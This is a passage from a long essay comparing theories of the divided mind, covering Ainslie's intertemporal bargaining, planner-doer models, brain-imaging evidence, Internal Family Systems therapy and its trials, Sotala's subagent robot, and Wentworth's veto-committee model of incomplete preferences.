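These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The other players here are the same woman on later days, and each will also want to make an exception just for that day.

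When two people play the game repeatedly, each may cooperate for fear that the other will retaliate. A later self can't punish an earlier one, but Ainslie argues that a lapse has much the same effect as a punishment, because people predict their own behaviour from what they have done before. If the dieter breaks her diet today, she will be less confident tomorrow that it will ever work, and so will have less reason to keep to it. She therefore treats today's choice as a test case for all the similar ones to come. Ainslie compares the result to a self-enforcing contract, which the parties keep without a court because they would lose more from the broken trust than they would gain by cheating. On this view, no arbiter decides between the dieter's interests, and willpower is the state of having too much to lose by giving in.

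Giving in today gains her 10 units. Her later rewards are worth about 33 to her now if she waits on all four later occasions and about 22 if she never does, a difference of 11. If we assume for simplicity that she will do one or the other, waiting today is worth it only if it makes her at least 91 percentage points more likely to wait on the later occasions. If the series has ten choices instead of five, 61 points are enough. A long series therefore makes a resolution much easier to keep, but a person who doubts that one evening makes any difference will give in however long the series is.

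The same reasoning explains a thought experiment by John Monterosso and Ainslie. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now. Resisting then seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, one cigarette seems harmless. She has a reason to resist only if her future smoking is still in doubt, so this cigarette must matter largely because it changes how much she expects to smoke later.

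At a conference, Ainslie asked his audience to imagine a game with similar incentives. Each person in turn would say either "defect", and receive one euro, or "cooperate", which gave ten cents to everyone in the room. Cooperating costs a player 90 cents, so she comes out ahead only if her example persuades at least ten later players to cooperate who otherwise wouldn't have. He tried the game for real money with a roomful of recovering addicts, but social pressure mattered more to them than the payments. Monterosso and colleagues had more success with a simpler experiment, in which people played a two-person dilemma at computer terminals and received false reports of their partners' moves. A reported defection reduced cooperation more, and for longer, than a reported act of cooperation restored it. The Victorian psychologist Alexander Bain had noticed the same asymmetry in the will, where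 one lapse can undo many successes.

If so much depends on whether a choice counts as a precedent, people who are tempted should look for reasons why this one doesn't. Ainslie thinks rationalisation is this search for exceptions. New Year's Eve seems a fair exception to a rule against drinking, but then so does a birthday, and then a friend's birthday. An obvious line, such as the one between some drinking and none, leaves less room for argument. Ainslie uses this to explain why most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, while only about 5 percent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. Dieters have to eat something, and any one diet seems replaceable. The comparison is weaker than it looks because dieters also get hungrier as they lose weight, which would make their task harder even if the line were clear.

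More direct evidence comes from a third group in Kirby and Guastello's experiment. These students chose freely every week, but the experimenters told them that their present choice was "the best indication of how you will choose every time". They took the larger sums more often than students who were not told this, though less often than those who had to choose for all five weeks at once. Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues later offered students four choices, two weeks apart, between a smaller sum in one day and a larger sum in ten days. Both bundling and the suggestion made smokers more patient, but not non-smokers, perhaps because non-smokers already had ways of avoiding impulsive choices.

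The suggestion may have worked simply because students took it as a hint to be patient. The rat experiment can't settle this because it tested only the addition of rewards, not the use of one choice to predict the next. So the evidence that bundling increases patience is much stronger than the evidence that people create the bundle themselves by treating choices as test cases.

Philosophers have also doubted that the bargain makes sense. Bach (2002), in a review of Ainslie's *Picoeconomics*, points out that the agent in the model always chooses at a single moment and can weigh later rewards only by their value to her at that moment. Bach asks how it can matter to her now how something will matter to her later, and why she should obey her own rule instead of giving in one last time. Part of the answer is in the arithmetic. The later rewards already have some value to her today, and the rule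 has force when she believes that 11 units of that value depend on what she does.

But if she knew that the fifth choice was the last, she would have nothing left to protect and would take the 60. She could foresee this at the fourth choice, so she would have nothing to protect then either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier choice, back to today's. The bargain can hold only if the series has no known end. Ainslie's imaginary game met this condition by stopping at an unpredictable point, and most people don't know which temptation will be their last.

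Scott-Kakures takes up an objection by the philosopher Michael Bratman. If someone abstained yesterday, that is evidence that she'll abstain today, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to abstain. When she consults her record, she seems to be predicting what she will do rather than deciding what to do. Ainslie can reply that the prediction changes what she has to gain, because an evening's abstinence is worth more to someone who expects a sober year to follow. For this to justify abstaining, though, tonight's choice has to influence the later ones and not just reveal what kind of person she already was. Ainslie says it influences them through her expectations. The experiments with suggestions don't test this, since they show only that people choose differently when they hear that a choice is revealing.

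The theory also leaves out a feature of weakness of will that has puzzled philosophers. As Scott-Kakures notes, a weak-willed drinker may judge that it would be better not to drink even while he is reaching for the bottle. On the hyperbolic curve, he just prefers the whiskey at that moment. Ainslie answers that the judgement is itself a bargaining move, a faint personal rule that takes the form of a belief about what is best, and that in this case the move has failed. This gives the judgement a place in the theory, but a drinker would probably say that he was stating what he thought, not trying and failing to influence himself.

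### Planners, doers and a muscle of the will

Economists had already divided the person in a simpler way. In 1981 Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a far-sighted "planner" who makes policy and a short-sighted "doer" who has to carry it out. The planner tries to restrain the doer, for instance by putting money into separate mental accounts so that savings aren't spent on everyday treats. The planner is essentially the rational agent of ordinary economics, and Ainslie complains that the doer had no clear basis. He thinks mental accounts need explaining too. Nothing physically prevents anyone from spending the holiday fund on shoes, so the accounts work only if people treat each violation as a precedent.

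Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (2006) modeled the two selves more exactly. In their model, a long-run self and a succession of short-run selves all care about the same satisfactions, but the short-run selves consider only the present. The long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, at a loss of satisfaction that increases with the temptation it has to resist. It can also limit the short-run self's options, as when someone on the way to a casino withdraws only as much cash as she is willing to lose. Fudenberg and Levine consider it an advantage that their model yields a single prediction. Ainslie's theory does not, because the same person with the same incentives may keep a resolution or break it, depending on whether she sees today as an exception. This may be realistic, but it makes his theory harder to refute.

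Ainslie objects that it isn't clear what stops the short-run self from taking control of its own wants. He also thinks the same interest can be a planner in one conflict and a doer in another. A man who values his friendships may have to restrain a wish for revenge, but his plans for revenge may also need protecting from a rash outburst that would give them away, or from a moment of panic. The interest in revenge is then a doer relative to the friendships and a planner relative to the outburst. If planning required special abilities that doers lacked, no interest could play both roles.

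*Timing and self control* identifies another problem with any model whose short-run self looks ahead for a fixed period. Such models can't explain why the length of a delay affects choices continuously. They also imply that a commitment made in the same period as the temptation is worthless, while one made a single period earlier can be very valuable, however long a period is. If a period is a day, a dieter gains nothing by locking the freezer an hour before supper, but if it is a minute, she can wait until the minute before supper. A hyperbolic curve avoids these jumps because value falls smoothly as delay increases.

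Some of these economists relied on the psychologist Roy Baumeister's theory that willpower is like a muscle, which tires with use and grows stronger with practice. Ainslie argues that such a strength would need a homunculus to direct it. By definition it acts against whatever the person most wants at the time, so something other than her wants must decide when to use it. The theory doesn't explain how this decision is made, or what prevents the strength from serving the temptation instead. Even a homunculus wouldn't explain why someone can resist cigarettes but not cake.

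The experiments also fit the muscle theory poorly. Baumeister and his colleagues reported that people show less self-control after an unpleasant task, but when Hagger and colleagues (2016) reran such a test with safeguards against bias, they found little or no effect. Even if the effect is real, it may not be exhaustion. Mark Muraven found the same reduction in people who only expected such a task later and so had nothing to recover from. Ainslie suggests that they were less willing rather than less able. He also cites a study of Orthodox Jews who smoke during the week but never on the Sabbath, and who report that abstaining that day takes little effort. If resolve worked like a muscle, holding back a strong habit all day should take the most effort, but if it depends on expectations, a rule that people are certain they will keep should be easy to keep.

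### One valuation system or two

Brain scans at first seemed to show the planner and the doer. Samuel McClure and colleagues (2004) reported that parts of the limbic system, which evolved before most of the cortex, responded only to imminent rewards, while areas of the prefrontal cortex responded to rewards at any delay. They later modelled choice as the sum of two exponential curves, one steep and one shallow. On this view, a person gives in to temptation when the steep system outweighs the shallow one.

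A single system could produce much the same pictures. On the curve from the worked example, 60 units are worth 60 now and 10 when they are five days away. An area that tracked present value would respond far more strongly to the immediate reward, and a noisy scan might miss its response to the delayed one. To distinguish the two theories, researchers had to check whether the supposedly impatient areas also track the value of delayed rewards, and Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) found that they do. According to Ainslie, their study and a later one by Alex Pine and colleagues showed that all the valuation areas respond to delayed rewards and discount them at the same rate. He adds that pigeons, which have no prefrontal cortex, also weigh larger, later rewards against smaller, sooner ones.

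The prefrontal cortex is still involved when people resist temptation. Bernd Figner and colleagues (2010) disrupted its left side with magnetic pulses. Their subjects then chose delayed rewards less often, although they rated each reward the same as before when considering it alone. For a doctoral thesis at Caltech, Sullivan (2015) scanned the brains of people aged 13 to 70 as they made choices about future money. The striatum, a reward-related area, responded much less to value in older participants. During very tempting trials, part of the left prefrontal cortex became more strongly connected with areas involved in valuation and in thinking about the future.

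So the evidence now favours a single valuation network that the prefrontal cortex can influence, but a stronger connection between two areas doesn't show how that influence works. Ainslie contrasts two possibilities, which he likens to wrestling a bear and riding a horse. The prefrontal cortex might overpower the valuation areas, which would fit the planner and doer, or it might steer them by bringing more distant rewards into the comparison, which would fit picoeconomics.

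The absence of two valuation systems isn't evidence against interests either. *Behavioral (pico)economics and the brain sciences* (2005) argues that the brain may well estimate value in particular places, but that interests are less likely to have their own locations. This fits how Ainslie counts the diet and the ice cream as two interests, because they win at different times of day and the same neurons could value both.

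### Whether interests need minds of their own

Ainslie's objection to the muscle theory can fairly be applied to his own theory. He describes self-control as a contest between "interests with full cognitive abilities". Taken literally, this means that the interest in ice cream remembers the dieter's earlier lapses, predicts how she will feel tomorrow and thinks up an excuse, while the interest in the diet sees through it. The dieter herself remembers, predicts and judges excuses when she controls her eating. If each interest can do all of this, the theory explains her self-control by assuming two more agents that already have self-control.

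But each interest in the theory can be understood as the whole person pursuing one of her rewards, which is why each has full cognitive abilities. The dieter has one memory and one ability to predict, and she uses them to pursue whatever she values most at the time. In the morning she works out how to avoid temptation. At nine in the evening, when she values the ice cream more than her diet, she uses the same intelligence to work out why today doesn't count. Saying that her interest in ice cream found a loophole just means that she found one while she wanted ice cream.

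Much of what Ainslie writes supports this reading. He usually describes the bargaining as among "successive motivational states", and the players in his imaginary game stand for one person at different times. He also criticises Fudenberg and Levine's model for lacking an integrated present self who can weigh a temptation against everything else she wants.

People often feel both pulls at the same moment. Ainslie insists on this, since he thinks real willpower involves looking straight at the temptation and refusing it. This seems impossible if the two interests are merely the same woman at different times. But at nine o'clock both the ice cream and the diet have some value to her, and she can feel the attraction of each without containing someone who represents it.

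On this reading, the theory has no homunculi, but it explains less than its vocabulary suggests. Its basic mechanisms need no intelligence. Rewards select behaviours, value falls with delay, and even a pigeon can learn to remove a temptation in advance. These mechanisms partly explain how an animal comes to pursue one thing rather than another without a designer choosing its goals, although the theory assumes that certain things are rewarding to the animal.

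The bargain requires far more of the dieter. She has to recognise that tonight's ice cream and next week's cake belong to the same category, remember how she has behaved before, and predict how a lapse would affect her confidence. Ainslie suggests that such abilities develop by trial and error, because foresight brings small but steady rewards. That could explain why a person who can predict her own behaviour keeps doing so, but not how she makes the prediction, because a reward can strengthen only what she can already do. To explain that ability, a theorist would have to break it down into simpler ones, as Minsky did with Builder, and the discount curve doesn't show where to start.

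## Internal Family Systems: parts treated as persons, and a Self that leads them

Ainslie's interests can be understood as one person who wants different things at different times. The parts in Internal Family Systems can't be understood that way, because they exist side by side and a therapist can talk to each of them. The American family therapist Richard Schwartz began to develop this approach in the early 1980s. The Self, which leads the parts, isn't one of them.

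Schwartz had been trying to cure young people of bulimia by changing how their families got along. When this failed, he asked his patients what went on inside them. He told McAllen (2025), for *The Rapid and Dubious Rise of the Internet's New Favorite Therapy*, that they described a critic that attacked them, a part that then felt worthless and lonely, and a binge that came to the rescue. This sounded to Schwartz like a family quarrel, so he tried the techniques he used on families.

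His model has three kinds of troubled part:

- Exiles hold the pain, fear or shame of an earlier injury, such as a humiliation at school. Other parts keep them out of awareness because their feelings can be overwhelming. Schwartz has had clients who couldn't get out of bed for a week when an exile took over.
- Managers try to stop anything from touching an exile, for instance by making the person overachieve or keep others at a distance.
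- Firefighters act once an exile's feelings have broken through. They try to end the pain immediately, perhaps by bingeing or drinking, whatever it costs later.

Managers and firefighters protect the same exiles but are often enemies, because managers dread the loss of control that firefighters cause. In an interview with Kseib (2021), *'These parts will fight to the end to protect you'*, Schwartz said that people are born with these parts rather than acquiring them through trauma, and that injuries force them out of naturally valuable states and into destructive roles. A therapist therefore tries to change a part's role, never to get rid of the part.

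"Blending" happens when a part's feelings and beliefs take over and seem to be the person's own. In *Introduction to the Internal Family Systems Model*, Schwartz (2001) describes someone who turns defensive in a quarrel with a partner, says nasty things, and later wonders who that was. Unblending means gaining enough distance to notice that the anger comes from a part. Schwartz says that the Self remains when all the parts have stepped back, and that its qualities are calmness, curiosity, clarity, compassion, confidence, creativity, courage and connectedness. He holds that everyone has a Self and that nothing can destroy it, though parts can hide it, as the moon hides the sun in an eclipse.

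### A session, step by step

A client called Ted has felt oppressed by an inner critic for as long as he can remember. Schwartz asks him to focus on it. Ted finds it in his head, where it looks like a giant, menacing version of his father, and says he hates it. Schwartz treats the hatred as another part and has Ted ask it to separate from him. Ted reports that it agrees.

Schwartz asks how Ted feels toward the critic now. In a calmer voice, Ted says he wonders why it needs to do this to him. The figure has shrunk and looks younger. Ted listens as the critic explains that it works hard to make him perform perfectly so that nobody will criticise him. It makes him feel terrible so that he'll be ready for other people's judgments. Ted feels grateful, and sorry that it carries so much fear of rejection. When he tells it this, it weeps and he holds it.

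Schwartz relies heavily on asking clients how they feel toward the part. He takes an angry or frightened answer as a sign that a second part has blended with the client, and a curious or compassionate one as a sign of the Self. Often he has to ask several times. In *The Larger Self* (2004), an article for Psychotherapy Networker, he describes his first meeting with Margie, who had been anorexic for 19 years. A part angry at the eating disorder had to step back, then one tired of fighting it, then one confused by it, before she said she wanted to help it.

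Ted's session covers unblending, the first of two phases named in *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder* (Ally, Veltz and colleagues, 2026). In the second, unburdening, the client imagines meeting the exile and going back with it to the painful memory. The client then brings the exile out of that scene and helps it let go of its "burdens", the extreme beliefs and feelings it has carried since. The protector then has nothing left to guard and can take up a milder role, and Schwartz says that a critic, for example, may become the person's biggest fan.

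### How literally Schwartz means it

Schwartz's earlier writings leave some doubt about whether he thinks parts are literally persons. In 2001 he explained the model's name by saying it is "as if" each person had a family of parts inside, and in 2004 he wrote of treating parts as if they were real personalities. He is more definite in his 2021 book *No Bad Parts*, where he writes that everyone is born with "many sub-minds". He equates parts with the "alters" of dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which someone seems to have several distinct identities. He thinks people with the disorder differ only because horrible abuse has left their parts more polarised and more cut off from one another. McAllen quotes another passage from the book, in which Schwartz denies that parts are imaginary, or that they are symbols or metaphors.

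Astral Codex Ten's *What Is Going On In IFS?* gives the example of a client who looks for whatever is sabotaging her relationships and finds a snake called Sabby. In the session, she is supposed to discover the snake rather than invent it, and if she offers Sabby a bargain, she has to find out whether Sabby accepts.

Schwartz also believes that parts have parts. In a passage from *No Bad Parts* quoted in SuperSummary's study guide, he says he found this "mind-blowing" at first but came to see a beauty in it, and he compares it to Russian stacking dolls. He has worked with a part of a part that had parts of its own, and he doesn't know how far this goes.

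Dennett and Minsky also divided parts into further parts, but they insisted that each level be simpler than the one above. Schwartz likes the nesting because every level resembles the others. The series may well be finite, but if the smaller parts are the same sort of thing as the larger ones, the smallest can still hold a conversation, and we haven't explained how.

### The critic and the Self as homunculi

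The homunculus objection applies to this model twice, first to the critic. The critic expects other people to reject Ted, believes that feeling terrible now will prepare him for it, and has acted on that belief for most of his life. This explains why Ted attacks himself, but not how anyone comes to fear rejection or act on a belief, because the critic does both just as Ted does.

The Self is a harder case because Schwartz never divides it. He writes that once Ted's anger had stepped aside, Ted seemed to know just how to help the critic, and he attributes this to an innate wisdom that everyone has. Working out what a frightened creature needs is probably the hardest task in the session, and it is the one the model explains least.

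Schwartz argues that the Self is inborn. Some of his clients had suffered daily abuse as children, and some had never been held or comforted, yet they showed the same compassion as everyone else once their parts stepped back. He reasoned that they couldn't have learned it from the people who abused them. But children also learn from teachers, friends and books, and these clients were with a compassionate therapist at the time. Schwartz says that his own presence is the most important influence on how quickly clients reach the Self.

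His procedure also affects what he finds. He classes any hostile or fearful attitude as a part, asks it to step back, and stops when the client is calm and kind, so whatever is left at the end is bound to be calm and kind. It's still interesting that so many clients get there, some within minutes, but this doesn't show that the calm state was underneath all along, or that it is who the client "really" is.

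A defender can answer that Internal Family Systems is a therapy and doesn't need a theory of agency, just as marriage counsellors can help couples without explaining how a husband comes to want anything. On this view, the model explains conflict and assumes agency, as Plato did with the thirsty man, so no regress arises. This seems right about the therapy, which only requires that clients can reach a calm state and that talking to their feelings helps.

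But Schwartz claims much more than that. In *No Bad Parts* he says the world needs a new model of the mind and rejects the ordinary belief that each person has one mind from which all thoughts and urges come. In the 2001 book he identifies the Self with the soul of the spiritual traditions. These are claims about what a mind contains, and the method's usefulness isn't enough to support them.

### Sotala's robot

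Kaj Sotala, who writes about the mind on LessWrong, twice looked the model up and dismissed it as nonsense. Later he tried it and found that it helped him. In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019), he asks what sort of machine would end up with parts like Schwartz's, and designs a robot using ideas from machine learning and neuroscience. He aims to show that something like the model could be true, and doesn't claim that the brain matches the design in detail.

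The robot learns by trial and error, but some errors could destroy it, so Sotala gives it pain sensors. When they register serious damage, the robot permanently stores the situation and the moments that led up to it. It uses these memories to train a "fear model", which estimates how close the robot is to another catastrophe. After burning its finger on one stove, it will be wary of other stoves. The stored memory, with the alarm attached to it, corresponds to an exile.

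The robot may already be in trouble by the time the alarm goes off, so Sotala adds a manager, a program that learns which actions tend to set off the fear model and blocks them in advance. If people protesting against unemployment have attacked the robot, for example, the fear model reacts to the signs they carry, while the manager keeps the robot away from their headquarters. A third kind of program, the firefighter, takes over once the alarm has gone off and tries to turn the alarm off.

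These programs compete for a shared workspace. Sotala takes this from global workspace theory, according to which the brain makes a small amount of information at a time available to many otherwise separate systems, and a person is conscious of whatever is in the workspace. In the robot, each program submits thoughts, feelings or intentions and backs them with votes. At every step, a lottery picks one submission, with chances proportional to the votes. If an intention to act stays in the workspace for several steps, the robot carries it out. A planning program proposes whatever it predicts will bring the most reward, but it has few votes.

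Suppose an intention has to win three draws in a row, and the planner casts five votes for making breakfast. If a manager casts five votes for thinking about something else, breakfast has a one in eight chance of winning any given three draws. If the manager casts fifteen, the chance is one in 64. The manager can therefore prevent breakfast by interrupting often enough, without a better plan or any view about breakfast.

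This could explain why procrastination is so puzzling to the person doing it. Another of the robot's programs composes a running story about what "I, Robby the Robot" have done. This program can access what appears in the workspace but not the votes, so when breakfast keeps disappearing from the workspace, it attributes this to Robby's forgetfulness.

Programs can also form alliances without negotiating. Suppose a curiosity-driven program proposes poking the stove, while the planner proposes cooking dinner. The manager gradually learns to vote for dinner because the alarm goes off less often when it does. It ends up allied with the planner, although neither the manager nor the planner has a model of the other.

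The design has a flaw that Sotala thinks people share. Managers and firefighters learn to keep the fear model from activating, even when this doesn't keep the robot safe. A manager may block thoughts of a danger, so the robot can't think clearly about it. A firefighter may hold the robot's attention on pictures of attractive robots, which gets rid of the fear but keeps the robot from making breakfast. In a person, a firefighter might use alcohol to get rid of shame.

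### What the robot explains and what it borrows

Sotala replaces much of what makes Schwartz's parts like persons with mechanisms. An exile's refusal to forget becomes a permanent memory, and a manager's devotion becomes a learned habit of blocking. None of the robot's programs has to care about the robot or understand why stoves are dangerous.

Sotala noticed that the instructions for reaching the Self only tell people to remove influences. He concludes that "being in Self" is the state of a mind in which no subagent has a disproportionate share of the votes, so the Self is no longer an agent. To explain why this state should be pleasant, he cites the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who suggested in 1998 that positive emotions lead people to play, explore and enjoy company, and so to build up skills and friendships. This is sensible behavior for an animal when nothing is threatening it.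 The explanation accounts for the Self's curiosity better than for its compassion, since someone who isn't afraid can still be indifferent to others.

A program that only casts votes couldn't have told Ted why it criticised him. Sotala suggests that the client's brain passes the part's reactions through the systems it uses to picture and talk to other people, and the client then meets, say, a talking fox. He points out that some novelists experience their characters as speaking to them. On this account, the client's general ability to imagine other people supplies the fox's face and conversation, much as Ainslie's dieter uses her one intelligence to pursue whichever reward she wants. Sotala's own parts hardly have characters. They feel to him like bodily sensations and fragments of desire, but he says the therapy works very well for him.

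The robot model is least useful for explaining healing. Sotala thinks that a "sympathetic listener" in the client's mind, the same one that would listen to a troubled friend, attends to the exile's memory. The brain then judges whether the client could now cope with what happened. Listening with sympathy and judging whether a danger has passed are the abilities that made the Self look like a homunculus. Sotala moves them from an inner ruler to other subagents but doesn't break them down into anything simpler, and the same is true of the planner's abilities.

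One reader objected that dividing people into mini-people isn't a reduction. Sotala replied that his subagents are more like simple learning programs, which try to bring about or prevent something by sending things to consciousness and learn from the results. That answer is fair for the managers and firefighters but weaker for the listener. Another doubt raised in the discussion was whether the subagents should count as agents at all. A learned expectation that mistakes lead to rejection could produce Ted's self-criticism even if nothing in him has the goal of protecting him.

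Sotala has since moved some way in that direction. *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"* (2022) describes parts as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times, according to rules that are partly innate and partly learned. He thinks they are more than a metaphor but not "full-blown subminds". His example comes from a case study of a client with a "confuser", a part that muddled her whenever she thought about something unpleasant. As he reconstructs it, the client once happened to get confused while she was uncomfortable, and the discomfort went away. Some learning system in her brain registered the relief, and afterwards discomfort triggered confusion.

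This is the same sort of process as Ainslie's selection of behaviour by reward, applied to a state of mind. It explains why the client's confusion seems to have a purpose although nothing in her intends it. But the explanation assumes that some states are uncomfortable for her and that her brain is built to avoid them.

Sotala also suggests that the brain stores a kind of snapshot of its state when it first learns such a response. If the client was six at the time, some of a six-year-old's feelings may return with the confusion, and to that extent she really is talking to a child part. MacIver (2021), in *My conception of parts work*, reached a similar view after a discussion with Sotala. He describes "stuck modes", which are bundles of emotional reactions, and says it is useful to think of them as person-like because each feels like a separate entity.

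### The clinical evidence

Therapists have adopted Internal Family Systems much faster than researchers have tested it. Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024), in *Internal Family Systems*, found 45,764 therapists on the *Psychology Today* website who mentioned using it, but only three studies that gave it some support. One was a 2013 randomised trial, co-authored by Schwartz, on patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Brownstone and colleagues count it as support for treating arthritis-related pain, and its authors called it a proof of concept. Another was a pilot study of depression in 37 college women. According to Matuschak, in *Internal family systems*, their symptoms declined equally whether they received this therapy or cognitive behavioural therapy, the standard alternative.

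The most impressive figures come from a pilot study of post-traumatic stress disorder by Hodgdon, Anderson and colleagues, including Schwartz. Thirteen patients completed 16 sessions, and a month later only one still met the diagnostic criteria. The researchers reported an effect size of 4.46; psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. But the study had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the thirteen would have improved with another treatment or none.

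A better test appeared in January 2026. In *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*, Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 30 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder to a group programme based on Internal Family Systems and 30 to one called Nature-Based Stress Reduction. Both programmes had 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. Clinicians' ratings of symptoms fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The Internal Family Systems patients came to more sessions and were more satisfied.

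The trial's registry entry, which Syfrah reproduces, calls the nature programme an "attention placebo", meaning it was included to give patients as much time and attention as the therapy did. By that standard, the therapy did no better than a placebo on the symptoms it was meant to treat. With only thirty patients in each group, though, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. In *New Research Milestone*, the IFS Institute welcomed the "large reductions" in both groups. The institute trains therapists in the method, and its partner foundation paid for the trial.

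The newest study, from November 2026, had no control group. Ally and colleagues followed 30 patients through the same kind of programme, and 24 completed it. Symptoms fell, most of all in patients who became more compassionate toward themselves and better at stepping back from their thoughts. Since the researchers took measurements only before and after the programme, they can't tell whether the compassion relieved the symptoms or the relief made compassion easier.

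Critics worry about harm as well as weak evidence. Brownstone and colleagues warn that encouraging people to split themselves into parts could be disorganising for anyone who already struggles to tell what is real, and note that former clients have sued practitioners over false memories. The American Psychological Association told McAllen that the therapy needs much more research before the association could recommend it for post-traumatic stress. In February 2026 the journalist Sigal Samuel, who had tried the therapy, wrote in Vox that she was sceptical of its assumptions. DB Recovery Resources' *Internal Family Systems therapy* (2026) reports that she and the psychiatrist Carl Erik Fisher discussed how it might help clients and also harm them "epistemically", in their grasp of what is true.

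McAllen's interview shows how that could happen. When she told Schwartz she was sceptical, he asked her to find the scepticism in her body and question it as a part, telling her not to think. She tried but got no answer. A client more eager to please might well produce one, and if she believes she discovered it, she may form a false belief about herself.

### Why a cure wouldn't settle what parts are

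Even if larger trials eventually show that the therapy works better than its rivals, it wouldn't follow that parts are agents. Addressing something as a person can help even when no one is there to respond. For example, people sometimes feel much better after writing a letter to a dead parent.

Several features of the therapy could help whether or not parts are persons. Patients spend hours with a kind listener, practise noticing a feeling without acting on it, and learn to be less harsh with themselves. Ally and colleagues describe unburdening as a form of "imaginal exposure", in which patients return to a frightening memory in imagination while safe. Therapists of other schools use exposure without mentioning parts.

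A researcher could try to isolate the effect of the parts by comparing two treatments that differ only in whether they invite patients to address their feelings as persons. But if the patients who were invited to do so did better, Sotala's account would predict that too. He thinks the method works best when people treat a part as a real child, because this brings the experience of being cared for into a memory of not being cared for. On this view, the patient's compassion produces the benefit, and the patient would feel it toward an imagined child too.

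Evidence that parts are agents would have to come from what they do. If Ted's critic remembered things that Ted couldn't, or adjusted its tactics to new circumstances while his attention was elsewhere, then treating it as something with beliefs and aims of its own would help an observer predict what Ted does. Symptom scores from before and after treatment can't show that the critic is an agent, because they measure how Ted feels, not what causes the feeling.

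## Committees of subagents in decision theory

Decision theorists arrive at subagents differently, by starting from a pattern of choices and asking what sort of chooser would make them. The usual answer is a chooser with a utility function, which gives every option a number, and the chooser always takes the option with the highest number. A familiar argument for this is that inconsistent choosers lose money. If a woman pays a penny to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for an apple, she has an apple again and three fewer pennies.

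In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that someone can avoid such cycles and still have no utility function if her preferences are incomplete, meaning that she neither ranks some pairs of options nor considers them equally good. He proposed describing her as a committee whose members each have a utility function. He thought this gave a theoretical basis to the idea that people contain subagents who constantly negotiate.

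### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth's example is someone who prefers any pizza topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. She won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. She isn't indifferent between them, because an indifferent person would make either swap if it were free. Nobody can make money from her by offering trades, because her swaps never form a cycle.

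Wentworth argues that she may have no hidden preference between mushroom and pepperoni, so it may be a mistake to give mushroom a slightly higher number and call her true preference unknown. The chooser might instead be a committee of two. One member gives 1 to any pizza with pepperoni and 0 to any without, the other does the same for mushrooms, and the committee accepts a swap only if neither objects. It will go from plain cheese to pepperoni, because one member gains and the other loses nothing. It won't go from pepperoni to mushroom or back, because one member would lose each time. Adding a penny to the offer doesn't change this if each member cares more about its topping than about a penny.

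This works for any preferences without cycles, provided the number of options is finite. Each option is a point in a space with one axis for each member's utility. The chooser prefers one option to another when it is higher on at least one axis and lower on none. The smallest number of axes that reproduces all her preferences is called their order dimension, and it is the minimum number of committee members needed. A chooser who ranks all the options needs one member, and the pizza eater needs two.

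With three toppings, someone who accepts any swap that lets her keep all her current toppings needs a committee of three. She won't trade a pizza with only anchovy for one with pepperoni and mushroom, so some member must rank the anchovy pizza higher. She also won't trade pepperoni alone for anchovy and mushroom, and the same member can't block both swaps. No member objects to extra mushrooms, so a member that ranks anchovy alone above pepperoni with mushroom must also rank it above pepperoni alone. To block the other swap, that member would have to rank pepperoni alone above anchovy alone, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to mushroom, so each topping needs a different member.

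### Preferences that depend on the path

Wentworth came to the subject through finance. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, he said he had hoped to model a financial market as a single maximiser of expected utility, which would have made it much easier to reason about. He then found that economists had already proved this impossible in general, even for an ideal market that nobody can exploit.

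The obstacle is the distribution of wealth. Suppose one trader prefers gold and another prefers shipping shares. If early luck enriches the first, the two together will later buy more gold at a given price than if it had enriched the second. An outsider who sees only prices can't tell why the market behaves differently in the two cases. Wentworth calls the distribution of wealth a hidden state. The market also has no preference between one distribution and another, and like the pizza eater it stays with the one it has, because no trader will simply hand over money.

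Wentworth treats individuals in the same way. Someone might prefer New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, and Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. These preferences look inconsistent until we divide "New York" into two states, one for each route. She can't move directly between these two states, so she has no preference between them, and a veto committee can represent her other preferences. Since human behaviour depends heavily on the past, he suggests that a committee approximates most of it better than a single utility function does.

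But dividing states by their history can make the theory too permissive. The woman with the fruit could say that an apple after three swaps is a different state from an apple before any. If every history counts as a new state, nobody ever returns to an old one, and no behaviour contains a cycle. The ban on cycles therefore rules something out only if the theorist can identify the hidden state independently. An accountant could look up a market's hidden state, but Wentworth doesn't say what a person's would be.

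### A contract between the members

By 2023 Wentworth had changed his mind about whether incomplete preferences are harmless. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, had persuaded him that the members of a committee would sign contracts with each other until the committee had a single utility function. Soares recounts their conversations in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, and Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, work through the argument with another pizza. This time John and David have to share one, and they value the toppings as follows:

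| Person | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David start with a cheese pizza and get three offers, each to replace their current pizza with a randomly chosen one. They accept only if both prefer the new pizza. Both like pepperoni better than mushroom, but David likes anchovy better than either and John likes it less than either, so together they don't rank anchovy against mushroom or pepperoni. Treating the unranked toppings as ties doesn't work, because mushroom and pepperoni would each tie with anchovy, and so with each other, even though both prefer pepperoni.

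The vetoes can leave both of them worse off. John blocks a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks a move from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can never go from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell propose that before the offers begin, John gives up the first veto in return for David giving up the second.

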